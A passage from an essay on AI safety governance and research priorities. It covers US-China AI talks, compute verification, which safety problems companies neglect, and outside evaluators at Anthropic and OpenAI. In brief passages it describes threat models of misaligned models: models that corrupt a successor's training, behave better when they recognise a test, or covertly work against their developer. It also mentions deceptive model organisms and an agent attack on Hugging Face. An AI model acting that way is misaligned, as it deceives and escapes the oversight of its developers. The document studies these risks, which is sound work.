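In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*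 (2026) reports a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Bessent's version is close to one of the two limits over which the defence department had dropped Anthropic, although the phrase "major military actions" could still allow AI to take smaller ones autonomously.

At the summit in Shenzhen that day, Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The new chip rule took effect the same day. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, but neither government has proposed a limit on how fast its companies may develop AI.

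Lee and Hedlin point out that the governments may have little to send through the incident channel. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents, bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, and the Accord does not create such a requirement. China's government has wide power over its companies, but several agencies share supervision of AI, and none of them is a specialised safety institute. Lee and Hedlin expect binding agreements that each side can verify to take a long time.

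### Checking a joint limit

To enforce a joint limit, each country would need something it could count in the other country. Computing power is the most practical choice, because only a few companies can make the best chips and large data centres need a lot of electricity. Satellites can find the data centres but cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect undeclared or prohibited training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on, in a form that hides its contents. Developers would keep enough information to prove how they had trained the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that each record matched a declared and permitted training run. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a secret run, checking 300 of the country's chips at random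 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

An international agreement to limit AI development works only if inspectors have a complete list of chips. Export controls make that list harder to compile, because companies that smuggle chips or rent them through third countries have an incentive to hide them. The agreement would have to cover data centres in places such as Malaysia as well as those in China and the United States. China might also refuse to declare its chips unless Washington relaxed the controls, which would give up part of the American lead before anyone knew whether the limit worked.

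The limit would need regular revision too. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year, a cap left unchanged for three years ends up allowing the equivalent of eight times as much computing. Each side would also worry that inspectors were stealing its methods, or that the recording software gave the other side a way into its chips.

Inspectors would not have to catch every violation immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms could keep holding back despite a long delay in detection if racing was clearly worse than pacing, but only despite a short delay if racing was nearly as good. Countries might differ from firms in many ways, but the same trade-off would apply. The more tempting each government found a secret race, the sooner inspectors would have to be able to detect it.

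## Which safety problems companies leave unsolved

A slower pace makes AI safer only if researchers spend the extra time on problems that would otherwise stay unsolved. Many of those researchers work for AI companies, which have commercial reasons to prefer some problems to others.

### A test for neglect

Companies will probably neglect a safety problem that meets three conditions:

1. It is hard, so a team that takes it on may have nothing to show for years.
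2. Solving it would not make a product better.
3. No single company would be responsible for the harm it caused.

Companies often work on problems that meet only one or two of these criteria. Robustness is hard, but customers want products that keep working when conditions change. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping with a crime doesn't benefit the user who asked for help, but without it, it would be clear which company to blame. A student who needs a thesis topic may also work on an easy problem, even if no company wants the answer.

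The third condition comes from Critch's November 2020 post comparing research areas. He observed that a harm is easier to define and punish legally when one party is responsible. Much of the harm he feared would come from several parties' AI systems acting together, so he expected research on the side effects of AI to stay neglected.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) suggests similar reasons why some risks get little attention. Companies work on what the law requires and on what makes users trust a product. They also prefer to work on harms that are easy to recognise, such as a violent image, and problems they can make quick progress on. The paper adds that universities tend to follow the industry, which has more money, computing power and staff. If so, academics may overlook the same problems that companies do. Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that their list rests heavily on their own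 perception.

### Critch's scores and forecasts

Critch scored ten research areas for how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". The table lists six of the areas, with his scores out of ten for neglect and for how much each area helps to prevent extinction or comparable harm.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
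|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Preference learning means working out what people want in a form an AI system can act on. Interpretability makes a system's reasoning understandable to people. Computational social choice uses algorithms to combine many people's views into one decision, as a voting rule does. Research on accountability makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it makes decisions.

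Critch expected companies to do the best job on the two areas he considered least helpful. He thought they would most likely use preference learning to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements.

His scores partly reflect how much attention he thought an area deserved, so nobody can check them exactly, but people can check whether attention has moved in the direction he predicted. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, published in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers as AI safety. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

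The forecast for preference learning looks right. The conference count includes 457 papers on alignment training, which overlaps heavily with preference learning. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) roughly estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at companies, work full-time on improving models' behaviour by repeatedly adjusting their outputs.

Many papers also address robustness, though 298 of them concern deliberate attacks, whereas Critch was thinking mainly of changing conditions. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers in this field may have too little incentive to work on defences compared with attacks. Its evidence comes from the papers cited in 37 reviews of the field, so it partly reflects what the reviewers chose to cite.

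Agent foundations remains very small, with 27 conference papers in eight years. In 2020 Critch guessed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, produced about half of the world's progress in the field. By 2024 the institute had moved away from the subject because it doubted that the work would produce significant results in time. The field may therefore be even more neglected than Critch forecast, but this does not show that more researchers would achieve much, especially since some of the people who knew it best had lost confidence in it.

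The forecasts for computational social choice and accountability are harder to judge because the conference count has no category for either, though it lists 26 papers under policy and governance. Critch expected interest in social choice to grow as people put more pressure on technology companies over decisions that affect all of society. He calls this pressure governance demand, to distinguish it from what customers will pay for. In 2020 he complained that a drug company could not handle dangerous viruses under rules it wrote itself, while a technology company could do much the same with dangerous AI. New York and the European Union have since passed laws that hold developers accountable for some of what they do, so demand for research on accountability should be rising.

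### Whether interpretability became commercial

Critch's boldest forecast was that interpretability would go from fairly neglected to well covered. He thought companies would use it to speed up their own development, and that for many of them it would become a crucial bottleneck in improving their products.

He was right that attention would grow. Interpretability is the largest safety category in the conference count, with 657 papers, or 28% of the total. According to Arb Research, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had interpretability teams by 2025.

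It is less clear that he was right about the reason. If interpretability had become a bottleneck, product teams would be asking for it, and neither count shows whether they are. In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The team made research on them a lower priority and later argued for a more pragmatic approach. This change could have come from commercial pressure or purely from a wish to make AI safer.

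Critch mainly hoped that interpretability would let institutions see enough of one another's AI systems to cooperate and to govern them, a use that companies have less reason to develop. He warned that he might lose enthusiasm for the field if commercial and military aims took it over. A large amount of interpretability work could therefore include very little of the kind he wanted.

### Eighty papers from three companies

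*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counts safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for work published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers, put each in the best-fitting of eleven categories, and used a language model to check their choices.

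Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also judged how much reason a company has to work in each category. They considered the company's reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes its product more useful. The last column summarises their view of usefulness.

| Approach | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | Yes, directly |
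| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, by helping engineers understand models |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes, by allowing uses where errors are costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 9 | Perhaps, through lessons about improving models |
| Preventing AI from seeking power | 3 | No, and it might make them less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Not soon |
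| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Only by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Very little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Yes, as AI agents become more common |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Only by allowing wider use |

Work on human feedback and interpretability accounts for 50 of the 80 papers. Usefulness helps explain why the most-studied areas have so many papers, but not why honesty and multi-agent safety have so few. Some work on honesty is hard. One line of research tries to recover information a model contains even when its answers contradict it, and Delaney and colleagues describe this work as often very theoretical. In multi-agent safety, nobody may know which company to blame when several systems interact badly, which weakens the effect of reputation and makes regulation harder to write.

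Companies may have a reason to avoid some safety research. If a company trains a model to deceive people so that it can study the deception (a "model organism"), the result could encourage new regulation or help a plaintiff prove that the company knew its products might be unsafe. A reader of the study pointed out that this depends on the results, since a company that tried hard to produce a deceptive model and failed would have evidence that alignment is easier than people fear.

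The totals also don't show differences within a category. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour forms of human feedback that bring quick benefits, like the method used to produce ChatGPT. They expected less work on debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments so that a person can judge work too difficult to check alone. Debate is closer to what people would need to supervise strong AI. The companies' work on testing has a different weakness, because a company that designs its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass.

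### What critics said about the count

Comments under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post that shared the study, question the study's data and judgements. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at DeepMind, wrote that the search had missed about half of his company's output on the subject. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers lacked the search keywords in their titles and that DeepMind's website did not link to them. He chose not to add them afterwards because that would have treated the companies inconsistently. The study also counted some short updates that Anthropic lists as papers, but not similar blog posts from DeepMind.

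These omissions matter more for comparing companies than for comparing subjects. Adding the five missing papers Conmy named would raise interpretability from 24% of the total to 28% and leave it in second place. But a search that can miss half of one team's work in a popular field could easily miss two or three papers in a small one, so the zeros at the bottom of the table may be undercounts.

Another commenter asked why the study had not listed control among the areas likely to progress slowly without outside help, since control had no papers and little commercial appeal. Delaney and colleagues had listed only model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They expected companies to take up control if researchers elsewhere showed it was promising, because they saw no particular reason for companies to avoid it.

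### Whether the gaps have closed

Their forecast for control has held up well. The nonprofit Redwood did much of the early work. By 2025, according to Arb Research, Anthropic had a control team and DeepMind had a team working on both control and tests for misalignment. Control also fits the commercial test better than it first appears, because it lets a company use a powerful model it does not fully trust.

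Their forecast for model organisms was too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic, though they said that Anthropic might continue the work against its commercial interests. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested lie-detection methods on a varied set of dishonest models. OpenAI studied how misalignment can spread beyond the behaviour a model was trained on. The conference count includes only five papers on model organisms, but it leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

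Multi-agent safety research has grown but is still small, with 45 papers in the conference count, about 2% of the total. None of the safety teams that Arb Research lists at the three companies is named after it. DeepMind has a team that studies game theory and interactions between agents, but in 2024 the team did not describe its work in terms of safety. Critch had expected companies to put plenty of effort into training agents to interact, since they would need this to run fleets of machines. He gave that area a neglect score of 0 for 2030 but thought most of the work would do little for existential safety.

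The attack on Hugging Face has probably given companies a stronger reason to study groups of their own agents, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI and everyone knew whom to blame. Failures among different companies' agents still meet the third condition for neglect, though they could do great harm even if every agent served its owner well. They are also hard to study, because rival companies would have to test their systems together, which could expose trade secrets and, as Delaney and colleagues point out, raise antitrust concerns.

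There is little sign that companies have filled the gap in safety by design. One approach aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk stays below a set limit. This is hard to do for today's models because nobody understands in enough detail how they reach their answers. A company that switched to this approach would also give up methods that keep improving its products for one that might at first produce a less capable system. By 2024, a British government agency had committed £59 million to such research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) lists verification, or checking that a system works as specified, among its priorities.

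### Harm after release

Delaney and colleagues looked only at research on developing safe systems, while Strauss and colleagues also asked what happens once people use them. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions.

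They then searched all the papers for subjects where released products carry high risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers covered any of these, compared with 6% of university papers. Just four papers in the collection covered moderation and filtering, although companies rely on filters to make their products safe.

The companies' choices fit the test for neglect. They published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, and the universities published 28. They published 8 papers on misinformation, compared with the universities' 53. Customers can often notice a wrong answer and complain, but misinformation mostly harms people who did not buy the product.

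The universities' low share suggests that commercial incentives are only part of the explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a school of thought that focuses on unlikely catastrophes caused by the model itself. Critch has nearly the opposite complaint, that too little research addresses the risk of extinction. But both object that researchers study models in isolation and pay too little attention to their effects on society.

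Chalkidis and Søgaard found an even larger gap when they searched the 2025 proceedings of leading AI conferences for work on harm to users' thinking and mental health. Of about 18,000 papers, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety in some form, but 10 dealt with these harms. Two of the ten concerned addiction to AI systems, and none concerned deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they let AI do the work. The technical documents that seven developers published with their models from 2022 to 2025 also gave these harms little attention.

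Deskilling meets all three conditions for neglect. It develops slowly over many conversations, so it is hard to measure. One remedy is to encourage people to use the product less. And if a student who has used four assistants can no longer write an essay alone, none of the four companies is clearly responsible. Addiction is easier to trace to one company, because a user may become attached to a particular chatbot. Families have already sued Character.ai over bots they describe as addictive. If such lawsuits succeed, companies will probably start to study addiction well before they study deskilling.

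### What the counts miss

Companies do not publish everything they learn. Publishing robustness research could help attackers, and publishing a method that makes models both safer and more useful could help competitors. Some staff may not want to spend weeks writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons. They did not include the long reports that accompany models, where OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work.

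This secrecy probably affects some gaps more than others. A company has a strong reason to hide a technique that improves its product, but little reason to hide a theorem about agents, so the shortage of work on agent foundations is likely real. The shortage of work on harm after release is less certain, because companies may study persuasion or addiction and hide the results from people who might sue them. Private research could still make a company's product safer, but regulators and outside researchers could not check the research.

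Staff numbers avoid some of these problems. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five developers it compares. It also estimates that 10 to 50 people work full-time on unlearning, compared with more than 500 on adjusting models' outputs. These are rough estimates from public information, and they measure effort rather than results.

The number of papers is not a good measure of results either. Ryan Greenblatt, who led an early paper on control, wrote in a comment under Stein-Perlman's post that counting them "isn't going to be a good strategy". He thought research outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety overall, but a count can't settle that because it is a judgement about quality. The conference count includes 657 papers on interpretability and only 9 on control, yet Rohin Shah expects Google's medium-term case for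 using Gemini internally to rest mainly on control.

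## What universities and nonprofits can do

A company that ignores deskilling or agent foundations may be making a sensible business decision. If anyone works on such problems, it will mostly have to be people whose pay does not depend on selling AI, which in practice means people at universities, nonprofits and a few government institutes.

### What outsiders have and what they lack

Less than a decade ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of chips. By 2025, training a frontier model took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Developers also keep their strongest models closed, so many researchers feel they have to join a company to do work that matters. They are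 only partly right, because some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so much of the money comes from donors. Coefficient Giving, the best-known donor, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI in about two years from January 2024. Anthropic now takes in that much in little more than a day. Britain's AI Security Institute started a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and the fund had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are among its backers, so some of the money in this government-led fund for independent research comes from AI companies.

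Researchers at universities and nonprofits are free to choose a question and publish the answer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. He also said that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks.

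Researchers at universities and nonprofits can also spend years on one problem, though many choose not to. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said that someone who expects AGI within two years may see no point in writing papers. University researchers will take on long projects only if they believe they have time for them.

### Research that no customer would pay for

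Universities can do work like the 2026 experiments on flattery by Cheng, Lee and colleagues well. Those experiments came mostly from Stanford. The researchers needed human participants and existing models rather than thousands of chips, and they were free to publish results that could help people sue AI companies.

Other neglected questions are much harder to study from outside. Someone who wants to know when a model began to deceive its users needs copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and only the developer has those.

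### What METR was allowed to see

Outside evaluators try to get around this problem by negotiating access. The fullest example so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining test scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

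METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, but with a wide margin of error. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the statistical range as 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but only tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

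METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His worry about a race is reasonable, but the public has to trust METR's judgement of evidence it cannot see.

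METR has given some reason for that trust by publishing findings that the company it was reviewing did not want. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that the risks from automated research were low (METR, 2026). One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

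According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for these reviews, though developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Donors therefore cover the salaries, and the companies provide access that METR could not buy elsewhere.

### What embedded evaluators are meant to do

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late:

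- A misaligned model may do its worst damage while the company is using it internally, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor.
- Much of the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot see by questioning the model.
- A model may recognise the test and behave better during it.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the first two. It happened during development, so testing the final model could not have prevented it.

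An embedded evaluator works inside the company, watches training as it happens, talks to staff and checks whether the safeguards work as the company claims. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot refuse its examiner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and can stop inviting them.

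### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

Both companies promised evaluators the access of an employee in September 2026. The table shows what most of the evaluators have received since.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
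| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six staff for four months; OpenAI decides which employees they can talk to freely |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run in the first phase |
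| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has nearly kept its promise with one evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have offices and company computers, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly disagree with them. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

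OpenAI has delivered less. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluators write that their access is "not comparable" to an employee's. They can ask for more access and will report any requests OpenAI refuses. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

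In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had advised against stopping the test. An evaluator who could read internal messages might have questioned that advice, but one allowed to study only a single training run probably would not have known about it.

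OpenAI's own employees may also hesitate to speak. In October the company dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, employees who saw colleagues dismissed have a reason to say less to outside evaluators.

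### Making a rule feasible before anyone demands it

Critch thinks the most useful thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety is to prepare for governance demand, the political and social pressure on developers to meet a standard. Lawmakers seldom require something that looks impossible. If the necessary technique is ten years away, companies can say, sometimes sincerely, that nobody could comply. That claim is much weaker once somebody has shown that the technique works. A company can provide the demonstration, but it may have to break with rivals who say it can't be done, an obstacle that researchers outside the industry don't face.

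Outside review of unreleased models is a recent example. In October 2025, before industry leaders were calling for embedded evaluators, METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report, drawing on unpublished internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. So when the White House Accord called for independent assessment in September, four of its signatories had already shown they could let outsiders study secret models.

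Evaluators have begun to turn this experience into standards. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. The next day, Anthropic announced terms that included some of these proposals. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions, called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. A legislator who wants to require embedded evaluators could start from these documents.

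Critch adds that researchers must not exaggerate how well a solution works, and evaluation is still weak in places. METR and Redwood's investigators had six days on site at OpenAI, over three visits, after the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that there were no good ways to oversee many agents working together. Evaluators could not yet comply with a law that required them to certify such a group of agents as safe.

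### Training researchers

Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's, Transformer reports. Plenty of people want to do alignment research, but there are too few places and mentors for them. More money for stipends would help only if someone also persuaded senior researchers to spend time on supervision.

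Universities have many more experienced supervisors than safety nonprofits do. But a supervisor who knows machine learning may have no particular insight into alignment, and some have followed students into the field. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings, partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to.

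Many trainees later join AI companies, which can pay several times as much. This isn't always a loss. Rohin Shah wanted people who could get safety improvements into Gemini, which a university cannot do. But a researcher who moves also takes on the employer's priorities, leaving one fewer person who might work on problems that companies neglect. Some people move the other way. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found what became METR, which had grown to 20 employees by early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

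### Whether outsiders stay independent

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR's critical reviews are good evidence that it has resisted this pressure so far, but they are less informative about how a newer evaluator would behave if it had one client and hoped for a second contract.

Commercial ties make the problem worse. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already ran a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the $1 billion attached to the deal as the amount each of the two companies expects to invest in AI safety over five years, which is different from a fee of that size. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess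 a developer with which they do other significant business. Apollo Research sells a monitoring product called Watcher, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but it is awkward for an independent evaluator to assess a company that might buy it.

A public fund could pay evaluators and assign them to companies, which would remove the financial conflict of interest and stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators. The evaluators would still need a legal right of access, because the fund would not determine what companies had to show them.

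Nonprofits can also become competitors, as OpenAI did. The pressure to do so is strongest on groups that need their own expensive models for research. A group that studies other people's models has less reason to become a developer, although it may still start selling tools to developers.

### Research without peer review

Safety researchers outside universities publish much of their work on their own websites and forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, because overworked academics do it unpaid and some leave it to ChatGPT.

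The people who read these posts tend to know one another, share funders and live in the same few places, so an idea can become popular because influential people like it. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability have rediscovered existing methods. In 2025 another group of researchers compared studies of scheming AI to 1970s experiments in which enthusiasts read too much into the signs apes made. The researchers wanted stricter evidence because they took the risk seriously.

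A compromise would be to publish quickly and then pay independent experts to look for errors in the result. That would suit ordinary experiments, but it would help little with METR's study of Anthropic, because the experts could not see the redacted evidence either.

### How much universities already contribute

Gavin Leech, who later co-founded Arb Research, argued in 2020 that the many people in the field who think academia has contributed little to alignment were overlooking most of its contribution. The community working explicitly on AI safety was tiny, even compared with a single academic subfield. Work on today's systems overlaps with work on near-term safety, which in turn overlaps with the long-term problem. So even if only a small part of each academic's work is relevant, the total could be large.

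The conclusion depends a lot on how much to discount work done for other reasons. Suppose 10,000 academics spend 5% of their time on relevant subjects, which equals 500 full-time researchers. They contribute as much as 100 specialists if their work is worth 20% as much as work aimed directly at the problem, but only as much as 10 if it is worth 2%. One reader of Leech's argument thought any discount between 10% and 98% was plausible, and another guessed that the small specialist community had done about 70% of the valuable work. Leech agreed that counting researchers was a poor substitute for measuring results.

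He also predicted that mainstream safety research would keep growing. The rising share of safety papers at the leading conferences suggests that it has, though many of the authors work for companies.

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum essay, argues for making safety a respected academic field because universities force people to state problems precisely. Readers replied that stating the problems precisely is the hard part. One suggested that specialists define the problems and academics solve them. Another warned that a university given money for a chair in AI safety might spend it on work its professors were already doing, and preferred to fund particular projects. Funding projects seems right for the neglected areas, where existing work under a new label would be least useful.

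### Whether outside research speeds companies up

When a nonprofit solves a problem that a company would have paid to solve, it subsidizes the company. The company can spend the money it saved on making its models more capable. If it was holding back a product until the problem was solved, it can release the product sooner.

Critch warned in 2024 that no field of research is sure to help humanity. He thought many researchers were looking for one so that they could stop worrying about corporate ethics or geopolitics. When someone finds a better way to make AI follow instructions, companies use it almost immediately, both to ship products and to build tools for their own developers. He advised researchers to work out who would use their results and for what. He did not think speed was always bad, and was pleased that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, since it showed the public what was coming.

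In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger described how partial success at alignment could make matters worse. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system. As its alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell long before it is safe enough to trust, and companies have a huge incentive to deploy it in between. He calls this stretch the "ditch of danger".

Outside research that makes AI models safer could also speed up their release, and the extra releases could cancel the improvement. Suppose the research halves the chance that a new model causes a disaster, from 10% to 5%, but also lets companies release two models in the time they would have needed for one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in that time is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost the same as the original 10%.

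Critch's readers objected that few researchers believe alignment work is certain to help, only that it probably will. They also argued that AI nobody controls could be worse than almost anything people would do with AI they did control, so alignment could be worth having even if it comes with faster AI progress. And staying out of the field would do little good, they said, if companies went ahead without a solution. These objections support alignment research in general, which Critch did not ask anyone to abandon, but they don't show that any particular project is worth its side effects.

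Critch's kind of analysis applies well to Redwood's research on control, which makes it both safer and easier for Google to use a model it does not fully trust. Whether the research reduces danger overall depends on whether Google would have used the model without it. Public tests for dangerous abilities are easier to justify, because they can give outsiders a reason to demand a delay.

### Safety startups

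Some people want to start for-profit AI safety companies. They concede that markets price safety badly, but argue that paying customers judge usefulness better than grantmakers, who may fund the wrong idea for years. Startups can also raise far more money. Investors put about $190 billion into AI ventures in 2025, by one estimate. One new AI company raised $180 million in a single round, as much as some of the largest safety funders give away in a year.

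Supporters compare AI to card payments, where the shop, the processor, the card network and the bank can each stop a fraud. A request to an AI system passes through filters, routing software and monitoring before the system acts on it. A startup could add a check at each of these points without waiting for a frontier developer. These checks would also help create demand through regulation, since a government can more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy.

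Critics answer that safety companies tend to drift towards whatever makes money, and point to Anthropic, which began with a safety mission and now advances the frontier. A startup can avoid that path by not training frontier models, but it still needs customers. A bank will pay for software that stops an AI agent from emptying its accounts. Unless a regulator requires it, though, the bank has little reason to pay for research on how its agents and other banks' agents might together cause a crash.
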